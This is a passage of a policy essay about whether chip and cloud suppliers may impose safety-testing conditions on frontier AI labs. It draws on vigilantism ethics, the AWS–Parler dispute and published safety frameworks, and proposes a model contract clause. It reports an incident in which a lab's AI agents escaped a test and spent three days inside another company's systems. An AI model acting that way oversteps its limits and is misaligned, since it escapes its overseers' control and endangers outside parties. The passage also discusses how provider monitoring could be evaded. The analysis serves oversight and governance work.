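Some writers describe private enforcement of this sort as vigilantism. The word is a stretch if taken literally. Chris MacDonald's *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law* (2025) covers only the "classical" kind, in which civilians use violence without authority to punish or prevent wrongdoing, and declining to sell chips is not violent. But his view in *Corporate Vigilantism vs Russia?* (Business Ethics Blog, 2022) applies here too. He doesn't think vigilantism is immoral by definition, but he thinks people who approve of a particular case should be able to say what makes it acceptable.

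### Hussain's conditions

The philosopher Waheed Hussain's *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012) gives the best-known account of when people may use their choices in the market to change how others behave. It discusses shoppers who boycott a company or pay extra for fair-trade coffee for that purpose.

Stanford CDDRL's short notice *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?* asks whether consumers who may press companies to treat animals better may also press pharmacies not to stock the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart not to sell books that offend them. Suppliers raise the same problem. A cloud provider that can make a lab test its model for cyberattack risks could also make it train the model to avoid criticising the provider's favourite politician.

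Hussain answers that a good result doesn't excuse a bad procedure. If a rich man bribes politicians to spend more on health care for the poor, the policy may be an improvement, but he has still corrupted democratic decision-making. Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* ("Is Ethical Consumption a Threat to Liberal Democracy?"), lists the five values Hussain wanted to protect: basic liberties, political equality, democratic deliberation, the legitimate use of coercion, and keeping political conflict from spreading into every part of life. Hussain concluded that people who use market power for social change must treat this as a step towards legislation.

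Suppose Nvidia announced that it would sell its next generation of chips only to labs that test every new model for dangerous capabilities before release.

1. Nobody may lose their basic liberties. Nvidia's rule would satisfy this condition, because the freedom to release an untested model isn't on anyone's usual list of basic liberties. A rule about which political opinions a model may express might not.
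2. The aim must be to advance a reasonable idea of the common good. Preventing attacks on hospitals easily qualifies. Making labs buy Nvidia's own monitoring chip, when a rival's would do, doesn't.
3. The formal democratic process must not have dealt with the issue already. This is difficult to apply. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce severe risks, and a California law of 2025 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. Nvidia could say that neither law requires the particular tests it has in mind. A lab could say that the legislators considered the matter and decided how much to ask for.
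4. The process behind the pressure must be representative and deliberative. Nvidia fails here. Its directors answer to shareholders, and the people whom an unsafe model might harm have no seat at the table.
5. The process must produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of a law. A published testing standard would satisfy this. Huang's "yes" to a hypothetical question, or Musk's good impression of some people at Anthropic, would not.
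6. The effort must aim to raise awareness and, if necessary, to put the issue before the legislature. A clause in a confidential contract fails, however good the clause is. So would a supplier that imposed tests on its customers while its lobbyists fought a bill requiring the same tests.

Nvidia could meet most of these conditions by publishing its rule and the reasons for it. The exception is the requirement of a representative process, which practically no company could meet.

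Hussain exempted people who choose on price and quality from all six conditions, because he thought markets need such choices to work. Giving compute suppliers the same exemption would have an odd result. SpaceX could give Anthropic notice in 2027 because it wanted the machines for Grok, and it would owe nobody an explanation. If it gave notice because it thought Claude was dangerous, it would first have to consult the public, even though Anthropic would lose the same machines either way.

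Fink and Schubert criticise Hussain for this in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*. They argue that, on his view, an ethical consumer who violates other people's rights can redeem herself by ceasing to care about ethics and shopping only for bargains. They also point out that ordinary price-and-quality decisions change society enormously, as Hussain admitted, so the effect on society can't be what separates ethical consumers from those who shop on price and quality. Nvidia's decisions about who gets chips first already affect which labs grow. Forbidding it to consider safety in those decisions would leave its power unchanged while ruling out one of the better reasons for using it.

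### Barry and MacDonald's reply

*Ethical Consumerism* (Kate MacDonald and Christian Barry, 2018) directly defends what its subtitle calls "market vigilantism". Matsuo sets out its main arguments.

The most important objection is that Hussain compared market pressure with an idealised democracy. Real legislatures hear far more from companies that lobby, donate and advertise than from ordinary citizens. Boycotting a company that has distorted the political process can make that process more equal. MacDonald and Barry also reject the comparison with bribery. Consumers who ask a factory for better conditions than the law requires aren't overturning the law, since the factory can meet their demands and still obey it. MacDonald and Barry see little use in asking whether the democratic process has already dealt with an issue, because legislatures rarely finish with a complicated problem.

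MacDonald and Barry's argument about legal minimums applies well to compute, since neither a lab nor its supplier breaks the law when the supplier requires more tests than the law does. Their argument about inequality applies poorly, because they were defending consumers who band together against powerful companies, and a chip supplier is itself a powerful company. The supplier may be a useful check on a lab that lobbies against regulation, but it has lobbyists too, and nobody has organised to check its power.

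They still think consumers should question how reliable their own beliefs are, look for further information when it is not hard to get, and stay alert to the difference in power between themselves and the people they are trying to influence. Matsuo builds on this to defend what he calls "restrained vigilantism". People may press for more than the law requires, and need not aim at legislation, but they should state whose interests they represent, publish accurate grounds for their demands, keep the damage proportionate, and hold back if they can't find reliable evidence. A supplier could meet all of these conditions without acting as a legislature.

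Companies probably need stricter rules than consumers. *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, by Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser, examines a July 2020 boycott in which more than 1,000 companies withdrew their advertising from social media, mainly to press Facebook to moderate harmful content. The boycott's demands included regular outside audits, a practice condition in the sense used here, though it came from customers rather than a supplier. The campaign hardly affected Facebook's revenue, partly because the organisers had limited it to a month.

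Lechterman and colleagues worry about corporate pressure because companies have far more money than citizens to make their views count, executives can take a political position without asking employees or shareholders, and a company that many people depend on can dominate them. They therefore argue that a corporate boycott must be a last resort, serve a cause of critical moral importance and have a highly plausible route to success. It must also do minimal harm to bystanders, with compensation where the harm is serious, and its demands must be public and come with a clear way to satisfy them.

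A condition in a new contract is milder than a boycott because the lab knows the terms before it commits and the supplier isn't withdrawing anything. The last-resort rule seems too strict for such conditions, since a supplier that waited until every other remedy had failed would be setting its terms after the lab had already released a dangerous model. The rule makes more sense for cutting off a lab mid-contract, when the lab's customers may also lose a service they rely on.

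### Equal terms and the freedom to refuse

Some legal scholars would restrict suppliers' discretion for a different reason. They regard chips and cloud capacity as infrastructure that everyone in an industry needs and few companies can provide. American law has long treated railways and telephone networks this way. A railway had to carry any shipper's goods on reasonable and equal terms, because otherwise it could decide which farms and factories survived.

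Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply this tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications, and argue that a few firms dominate the lower layers. Their remedies include non-discrimination rules, which would require a cloud provider to serve similar customers on similar terms, and structural separation, which would stop a company from owning a layer that its competitors depend on. They also favour publicly owned computing capacity.

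On the strictest version of neutrality, a supplier should pay no more attention to a lab's conduct than a telephone company pays to its callers' conversations, which would rule out any safety condition the law did not require. Railways followed a looser standard and could refuse badly packed explosives, so long as they refused them from every shipper. By that standard, Northfield may require tests before release if it requires them of every frontier lab it serves, but it may not demand them of Calder and excuse a lab it likes better. A uniform written standard therefore fits neutrality quite well, while Musk's policy, under which he judges whether a lab is taking "the right steps", fits it very poorly.

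Suppliers usually reply by appealing to freedom of contract. Nobody has a right to Nvidia's chips, and a lab that dislikes the terms can decline them. This is a good answer to the charge of paternalism, because a lab that freely agrees to be tested has consented to it. It is less convincing when chips are scarce, because a lab that can't find enough compute elsewhere may accept almost any terms.

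Freedom of contract would let a supplier insist on tests for cyberattacks, but it would also protect far worse clauses, such as one requiring flattering answers about the supplier's chief executive. The reply establishes that suppliers may generally ask for what they like, but it doesn't settle what they ought to ask for.

### Suppliers that build rival models

SpaceX, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build AI models that compete with those of the labs they supply, so they could use a safety condition to hurt a rival.

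Delay would be the easiest way for a compute provider to use safety conditions against a customer whose models compete with its own. If the provider takes an extra month to approve a safety report, the customer's new model comes out a month late, and the provider's own model has less competition in the meantime. The provider could do this without lying, just by being thorough. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $5.7 billion a month. If a month's delay cost it a tenth of a month's earnings, it would lose about $570 million, some of which would go to whichever rival its customers tried instead.

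Safety reports also contain commercially valuable information. A serious test of dangerous capabilities shows how good a model is at programming, biology and planning, often weeks before its release. A badly drafted clause would give a competitor this information for free.

Lechterman and colleagues warned that companies might use boycotts to fight proxy wars against competitors, and that the public often couldn't tell whether a company's stated reasons were authentic. Rivalry does affect supply in this industry. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's access to its models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, openly gave a commercial reason, saying it would be odd for his company to be selling Claude to OpenAI.

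Financial interest can also make a supplier too lenient. Amazon, Google and SpaceX all profit from Anthropic's business, so any of them might go easy on it. Leniency may be a bigger danger than sabotage while the labs are such good customers. It would also be harder to spot, because a lab will complain about unfair treatment but not about a test that was too easy.

Oracle and CoreWeave are better placed to set a condition because they have no frontier models, though they also depend on the labs' money. Nvidia is in between, since it has models, safety products and a stake in OpenAI. A supplier with a rival model could reduce the conflict of interest by applying the condition to its own models and by having an outside evaluator read the lab's reports and tell the supplier only whether the lab had passed. Structural separation would remove the rivalry altogether, but it would mean breaking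 up some of the largest companies in the world.

### Amazon and Parler

The cloud provider AWS judged the practices of one customer, the social network Parler, hastily and under a general rule. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the company's account the following night.

AWS said that it had been reporting a growing number of violent posts to Parler for weeks. Parler removed some of them, but not always quickly. Parler had proposed using volunteers to find such posts, which AWS did not believe would work. AWS also objected that Parler's chief executive, John Matze, had said publicly that he didn't feel responsible for what had happened. Its lawyers later told a court that Matze had admitted to a backlog of about 26,000 reports. AWS concluded that Parler couldn't comply with its terms and posed a real risk to public safety.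 It offered to preserve Parler's data and help it move.

Matze called the decision part of a coordinated attack by the technology giants on a competitor, since Apple and Google had just removed Parler from their app stores. Parler sued AWS on 11 January, making an antitrust claim and arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. It also argued that AWS was holding it to a stricter standard than Twitter, another AWS customer, where threats against Vice-President Mike Pence had been circulating. AWS answered that it did not host Twitter's feed and that a separate clause let it suspend a customer immediately.

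On 21 January a federal judge, Barbara Rothstein, refused to order AWS to restore the service. She noted that Parler hadn't denied being in breach when AWS acted. Parler dropped the federal case in March and filed a new one in state court.

AWS may well have been right about the danger. Parler's moderation was plainly failing, and people might have died if AWS had waited a month. But AWS's policy banned violent content without saying what would count as an adequate system for removing it, so Parler couldn't have known in advance whether volunteer moderators would be enough. Parler had about a day to find another host for its millions of users. Nobody outside AWS reviewed the decision before it took effect, and the judge who reviewed it afterwards was deciding only whether AWS had probably kept to its contract, not whether it had been fair.

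Apple's treatment of Parler was a little better. It gave Parler only 24 hours to submit a plan to improve moderation, but it left Parler a way to return, and in April it agreed to readmit the app after Parler had changed its practices. A frontier lab would need much longer than 24 hours, because moving a large training run to another provider takes months, if any provider has spare capacity.

### Giving up some discretion

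A supplier could answer part of the objection by binding itself before any dispute arises. It should start by publishing its criteria. Northfield's public standard could state which dangerous capabilities a lab must test for, when it must test for them, and what Northfield will do if it doesn't. Any lab could then work out what it had to do, legislators could borrow or reject the text, and critics could check whether the standard favoured Northfield's own products.

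The standard should apply equally to every customer that trains models above a certain size, and to any models the supplier develops itself. If Google wanted a testing clause in its contracts, Gemini would have to pass the same tests, run by the same evaluator, before release. This would satisfy the railway version of the neutrality view. It would also discourage sabotage, because a test designed to hold back a rival would delay Google's models too.

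Notice matters most in the middle of a contract. Northfield might give Calder 60 days to correct a missed test and hold back only new chips in the meantime. It would need an exception for emergencies, such as an agent that is attacking a hospital from its cluster. The exception should cover only what is needed to stop the attack, and should lapse after a few days unless somebody independent agrees to extend it.

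A lab should be able to appeal a supplier's decision to a neutral body. In many large construction contracts, the two sides appoint a standing panel of experts at the outset, and the panel's decisions bind them unless an arbitrator later decides otherwise. A panel for compute would need people who understand AI testing, and neither side should be able to dismiss them on its own.

There is also a precedent from the month AWS dropped Parler, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account after the Capitol attack and referred the case to its Oversight Board, which it funds through a trust. In May 2021 the board upheld the suspension but criticised Facebook for making it indefinite, a penalty its rules did not contain, and gave the company six months to correct this. Facebook then set a two-year term. The board had no public mandate and depended on Facebook's money, but it made the company follow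 published rules.

None of this would make a supplier representative in Hussain's sense, and only a mandate from an elected government could come close to that. But a lab that had the published standard, the 60 days and the panel could no longer complain that its compute depended on one executive's opinion of it. Its remaining complaint would be that the standard was too strict, which it could take to the panel while its existing machines kept running.

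## Whether a supplier is competent to judge, and what a clause could say

The competence objection is that a supplier's criteria could be wrong even if it published them, applied them to everyone and allowed appeals. Experts disagree about which practices make a frontier model safe, and a supplier knows less about a lab's models than the lab does. If the supplier writes its best guess into a long-term contract, the lab may have to keep following a bad practice for years.

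### How far the experts disagree

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frontier safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Google DeepMind got 20% and Meta 21%, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave them 20% and 5%. The ratings differ because the paper counted only what each policy commits the company to, while AI Lab Watch also looked at things like published research. Both methods are reasonable, but a supplier choosing between the two labs on safety would get a different answer depending on which rating it used.

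The disagreement is smaller on some subjects. According to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, most published policies use nearly the same test for biological risk, which is whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the methods for assessing models that act autonomously as still evolving. The AI company Cohere left self-replication out of its policy because it thought the research was too immature.

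Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 75% on governance, which includes who can stop a release, but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. A supplier would therefore be better placed to ask who at the lab can veto a release than how the lab estimates the chance that an agent escapes.

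Even the labs find their own models hard to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that the decision relied more on subjective judgement than it would like. Huang was right that Nvidia's ability to judge its customers is limited.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, shows how a contract could lock in a bad rule. The policy required a round of tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the extra time had made the tests better. It had also replaced some placeholder tasks with what it considered a stronger test, which was arguably another breach. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that its staff wouldn't rush. If Northfield had copied the three-month rule into a ten-year contract in 2023, Calder would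 have to keep to that schedule until 2033.

### Writing, judging and punishing

These are good reasons for a supplier not to invent technical rules, but weaker reasons against safety conditions in general, because a condition involves three jobs and the supplier does not have to do all of them.

Somebody has to write the standard. This takes knowledge of how models fail, and experience of more than one lab.

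Judging whether the lab has met the standard can be easy or very hard, depending on how the standard is worded. A paralegal could tell whether Calder published its test results before a release. To decide whether those results show that the model can't help build a weapon, Northfield would need biologists, and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

Deciding on the sanction is closer to a supplier's normal work. Northfield knows when the next chips arrive and which jobs run on which machines. It can find out whether stopping Calder's training would also cut off a hospital that uses one of Calder's released models. An AI safety researcher would know little of this. Suppliers already make such decisions about customers who don't pay. Northfield has the skill, though it might be biased towards a good customer (see the last section).

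### What the suppliers' own policies cover

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have each published a frontier safety policy, so they have some expertise. But all three wrote the policies for their own products.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers Microsoft's own models and other companies' models that it heavily retrains. It tracks five dangerous capabilities, and for three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy) it describes low, medium, high and critical levels of risk. Microsoft added the other two, loss of control and harmful manipulation, in February 2026, but has no thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them. Five months later, OpenAI, one of Microsoft's largest compute customers, lost control of agents during testing. Microsoft could not have used its own policy to rate how serious such a failure would be.

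Amazon's framework also covers only the models Amazon develops. It sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not for loss of control. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon won't deploy it without safeguards approved by its senior leaders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, doesn't list Amazon among the eight companies with conditions for halting a model's development.

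Nvidia's policy is the furthest from what a frontier lab needs. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models. They rate hazards in its products with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The highest possible score is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64. Severity is scored as duration plus speed of onset, regardless of how many people are harmed. A robot arm that instantly kills one worker would get the maximum severity score, 2 + 2 = 4, while a pandemic that spread gradually and killed millions would get 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The formula may be useful for comparing warehouse robots, but it would be a poor guide to whether a lab is controlling catastrophic risk.

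On Stelling and colleagues' criteria, Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18% and Nvidia 16%, compared with 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI. The scores measure written commitments rather than what the companies do, and Microsoft and Anthropic have both revised their policies since. Amazon would still be judging a customer whose policy scored almost twice as high as its own.

Oracle and CoreWeave, which have the least conflict of interest, are not among the twelve companies with a published policy, so they have shown the least expertise.

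Security is the exception, because cloud providers protect valuable data as part of their business and a lab's model weights are stored on their machines. Amazon, for example, bars the staff who run its data centres from accessing the software on the computers there, and encrypts the models it trains on its cloud. Northfield could competently write its own rule on protecting weights.

### Borrowing somebody else's standard

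A bank that lends money for an office block requires the borrower to follow the building code and let an independent surveyor inspect the work, and then decides whether to pay the next instalment. It doesn't decide how thick the beams should be. Similarly, marine insurers usually require a ship to keep its "class", a certificate from a classification society, which publishes construction rules and surveys ships against them.

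This doesn't always work. Shipowners pay the societies and can choose between them. The tanker *Erika* had a valid certificate from the Italian society RINA when it broke in two off Brittany in December 1999, and French courts later held RINA partly responsible. But an insurer that wrote its own rules for hulls would probably have done worse.

A compute supplier has several standards and reviewers to choose from in late 2026.

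| Option | What it demands of the lab | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own frontier safety policy | Whatever the lab promised, usually tests for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards | Mostly the lab's executives |
| Safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | A safety framework with measurable risk tiers, a report on each model, outside evaluation in most cases, and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office |
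| California's SB 53 | To publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents | California's emergency office receives the reports, and the attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Independent audit | Anything from a check on procedures to a full review of the risks | An outside firm or research group |
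| Embedded evaluators | To let outsiders work inside the lab | The evaluators |

The lab's own policy is the easiest to cite, because a lab can hardly call its own promises unfair. But the promises are often vague. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Labs also break their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without the model card (a summary of test results) that its policy had led people to expect. And a lab can rewrite its policy whenever it likes. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0.

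The EU chapter is better, because outsiders wrote it and it applies the same text to every company that signs. It requires at least one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, so a lab can't wait until a model is dangerous to define the next level of danger. But the lab still defines the tiers. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The documents go to the AI Office in confidence, so a supplier wouldn't see them. Northfield could reduce these problems by requiring Calder to meet the chapter whether or not it had signed. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample policy, based mainly on the chapter, that anybody may copy for free, although METR warns that it may not follow the code fully.

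California and New York rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires a lab to follow the framework it publishes, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Losing chip supply for the same violation would be a far larger penalty. Incident reports are the most useful part of the state laws for a supplier, since it can ask for copies of reports the lab already has to write.

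The laws are also less independent of the labs than they look, so a supplier that cites them is partly citing the labs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Microsoft has since revised its framework to match the new rules.

The AI auditing profession, which is supposed to provide the independent check, barely exists. According to the newsletter AI Central, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing the company's risk reports. Anthropic promises to pick reviewers with expertise and a reason to be candid, but it requires an outside review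 only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether they worked.

Anthropic also bars any organisation with a financial interest in it from acting as a reviewer, which rules out most of its big suppliers because they own shares in it. The rule seems a good one for a supplier to adopt as well.

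Embedded evaluators would be auditors who stay at the lab, so they could notice things that never reach a report, such as a test that a manager cancelled. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. But the evaluators won't be much use to a supplier if the lab can remove them or forbid them to tell anyone what they saw. They may also come to share the lab's views after a year of working in its offices.

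AI Central objects that neither audits nor embedded evaluators deal with the engineering failures behind OpenAI's July incident, such as weak test environments. This seems too pessimistic, because an evaluator with access to the test plans could ask what would happen if an agent got out. The newsletter also argues that developers who release their model weights may have no central organisation for an evaluator to join. That may be true of a volunteer project, but a customer renting 50,000 chips would have one.

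The most promising combination uses the EU chapter as the standard, has an outside reviewer judge whether the lab meets it, and leaves the sanction to the supplier. If the lab already has embedded evaluators, one of them could be the reviewer.

### A model clause

Here is a short version that Northfield could put in its contract with Calder.

1. **Trigger.** This clause covers every model that Calder trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, on Northfield's machines or anyone else's, from the start of training.
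2. **Duty.** Calder must keep and follow a written safety policy that meets the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. The firm commitments in Calder's policy on the day of signing are the minimum. Calder may change its policy, but it must keep to the minimum until the reviewer finds that the new text protects outsiders at least as well.
3. **Evidence.** The two sides appoint a reviewer with no financial interest in either. Before Calder releases a model, before it lets the model work inside the company without a person approving each step, and whenever Calder changes its policy, the reviewer tells Northfield whether Calder is meeting its duty. The answer is "yes", "no" or "not enough information", and the reviewer does not pass on test results.
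4. **Cure.** Unless the answer is "yes", Calder has 60 days to put things right. It may not release the model in the meantime.
5. **Sanction.** If the answer is still not "yes" after 60 days, Northfield stops installing new chips for Calder. After another 90 days it may stop Calder from training on the cluster, but must keep running the models that Calder has already released. After another 180 days it may end the contract. Calder pays for capacity that it can't use, minus whatever Northfield earns by renting it to somebody else. If Calder's work on the cluster is causing severe harm, Northfield may stop that work at once, for up to five days unless the reviewer agrees to more.

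The first paragraph uses the threshold in SB 53. The words "or anyone else's" stop Calder from avoiding the clause by splitting its work between suppliers.

The payment rule is meant to keep Northfield honest. If Calder stopped paying, Northfield would lose money every time it enforced the clause, and would probably stop enforcing it. If Calder paid in full while another customer rented the idle machines, Northfield would earn more by finding fault. Under the rule in paragraph 5, Northfield earns about the same whether or not it enforces the clause.

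Northfield keeps running the released models because Calder's customers have done nothing wrong. Either side could take a dispute to the neutral panel described in the last section.

### If the lab weakens its own policy

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is a good test of paragraph 2. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations:

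- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model capable enough to greatly speed up AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead first.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until it matches them.

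Anthropic's reason was that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited increased competition and a lack of effective regulation.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes many outsiders as believing that Anthropic had broken its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, replied that the policy had always let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of something more binding. Both sides have a point. Anthropic never hid its right to change the text, but a promise that lapses when rivals don't copy it is worth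 a good deal less than an unconditional one.

The revision also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its board must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

Suppose Calder signed with Northfield in January 2026, when its policy still had the old kind of pause, and made the same revision in February. If the contract had required Calder to follow its published policy, the revision would have changed Calder's obligations under the contract, and Northfield could have done nothing about it. If the contract had instead required Calder to keep following the whole January policy, Calder would still be bound by every outdated test in it.

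Under paragraph 2, the reviewer compares the two texts. The new risk reports would pass easily, but the new rule on pausing would not, because Calder would now keep training in some cases where it would once have stopped. So Calder keeps the old pause rule under the contract, alongside the new reports. This comparison is feasible, since Stelling and colleagues also found places where companies had weakened their policies, though they admit that scoring involves judgement.

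The sanctions would start only if Calder trained a model that the old rule would have stopped. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen, and the same would be true of Calder, so the sanctions would not start yet.

At that point Calder would make Anthropic's argument, that a pause by one careful lab helps the careless ones. Northfield's best answer is to put the same clause in its contracts with every frontier lab. If most big suppliers did this, Anthropic would start to have the evidence about competitors that it asks for, and its promise to delay might come into force. But that promise depends on *every* relevant competitor, and a lab with its own chips needn't sign anything. The panel could therefore be allowed to lift the pause if Calder showed that a rival outside the clause was about to release a comparable model with weaker safeguards. It should ask for good evidence,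 because a lab can nearly always name such a rival.

A worse side effect of the clause is that a lab that knows its promises will bind it for years has a reason to promise less before it signs. The EU chapter limits this only slightly, because the lab still sets its own tiers. Paragraph 2 therefore counts only firm commitments. Anthropic already publishes a separate roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Calder could do the same, which would let it set ambitious goals without risking its chip supply.

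### If the lab reports an incident honestly

Suppose Calder has an accident like OpenAI's. According to AI Central, OpenAI's agents got out of a test through an unknown flaw in its internal network software and spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had switched off some safety systems for the test. On a Monday, Calder discovers that its agents have escaped, and on Tuesday it tells Northfield and the reviewer.

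The clause as written would be bad for Calder. The reviewer would probably decide that Calder hadn't followed its containment policy, and Calder would have 60 days to fix the problem or lose its next chips. A lab that had the same accident and kept quiet would lose nothing unless somebody found out.

Suppose, for illustration, that the sanction would cost a lab $400 million and that a hidden incident has a 30% chance of coming to light. Reporting then costs $400 million for certain, while hiding costs $120 million on average (0.3 × $400 million). To make hiding as expensive as reporting, Northfield would need to add a concealment penalty of about $933 million, since 0.3 × ($400 million + $933 million) is about $400 million. Lowering the cost of reporting would be much easier.

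In American aviation, for example, pilots who unintentionally break a rule can report it within ten days to a programme that NASA runs, and the regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licences for it. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The clause needs a sixth paragraph:

6. **Incidents.** Calder must report any serious incident to Northfield and the reviewer within 72 hours of discovering it. If it does, the incident is not a breach. Calder must then explain the cause within 30 days and make whatever changes the reviewer considers necessary. If Calder hides an incident, or has another with a cause that it promised to fix, Northfield may apply paragraph 5 without the 60 days.

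Unlike the aviation scheme, this protects a lab even after an accident that hurt somebody. Northfield most needs to hear about those accidents, and the victims can still sue. Northfield also keeps its emergency power, so it could stop the escaped agent on Tuesday without punishing Calder for reporting the escape.

The paragraph should not protect recklessness. But labs switch off safeguards on purpose to find out what a model can do at its worst, so the reviewer should judge recklessness by whether Calder had a serious plan for containing the model while the safeguards were off.

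If Calder's repairs cost $50 million, reporting is now cheaper than hiding, which would cost $120 million on average. But this depends on the 30% chance of discovery. If the chance were only 10%, hiding would cost $40 million on average, and Calder would do better to keep quiet.

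## Whether a supplier could verify compliance

A lab that hides an accident or skips a test is counting on nobody finding out. If Northfield can't tell whether Calder tested its models, only labs that would have tested anyway will comply with the testing clause. How much Northfield can tell depends on whether it still runs the machines and on what Calder promised.

### What a cloud provider can see

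Cloud providers already collect a lot of information about their customers, mostly for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues used interviews and providers' privacy policies to describe what information providers have and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Could the lab falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
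| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between computers | Yes | Yes, by changing how the job runs, which probably slows it down |
| Single computers | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Yes, in the same way |
| The work itself | Code, data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable |

A supplier could use billing records alone to estimate how much computation a lab's training run might have used. Suppose Northfield's 50,000 chips are Nvidia H100s, an older model that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that Calder's training job gets 40% of that, the share Heim and Egan (2023) assume in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. The cluster then does 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The model clause in the last section applies to models trained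 with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the cluster would reach that threshold in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. Newer chips would take less time.

So if Calder has had the whole cluster for three months, Northfield knows that Calder could have trained a model the clause covers. It doesn't yet know whether Calder did, because Calder could have used the same chips to train twenty small models or answer customers' questions.

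Network and power patterns help narrow this down. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data with each other at regular intervals, and little traffic leaves the cluster. Chips that serve customers send a steady stream of short messages to many outside addresses, and they are often less busy at night. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that could tell AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, although researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. They worry that a 5% error rate is too high if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator. Errors would matter less to Northfield, which could call Calder to check.

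Northfield would almost certainly know when Calder was training a very large model. Heim and Egan point out that few companies train at this scale and that providers often design the cluster for the particular customer.

Northfield still couldn't learn from these records whether Calder had tested the model. From outside, a capability test looks like any other use of a model, and it takes far fewer chips than training does. Northfield would have to read Calder's code and data, which providers promise not to do unless they must to keep the machines running or to comply with the law.

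Northfield also can't see anything Calder does on another provider's machines, although the clause covers models Calder trains there. A company that owns chips and pays another company to run them, as in Anthropic's new leases, may see even less than Northfield, perhaps only what the operator passes on.

### What a chip supplier can see

A chip seller knows who bought its chips and where it sent them, but Heim and Egan conclude that it can't monitor what anyone does with them after delivery. It still has four ways to learn more or apply pressure.

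A supplier's closest contact with a lab is through technical support. Nvidia's engineers work directly with labs to make their models run faster, so they probably know the size of a cluster and roughly what it is for. But they depend on the lab's goodwill, and a lab would stop inviting them if it thought they were reporting on its safety tests.

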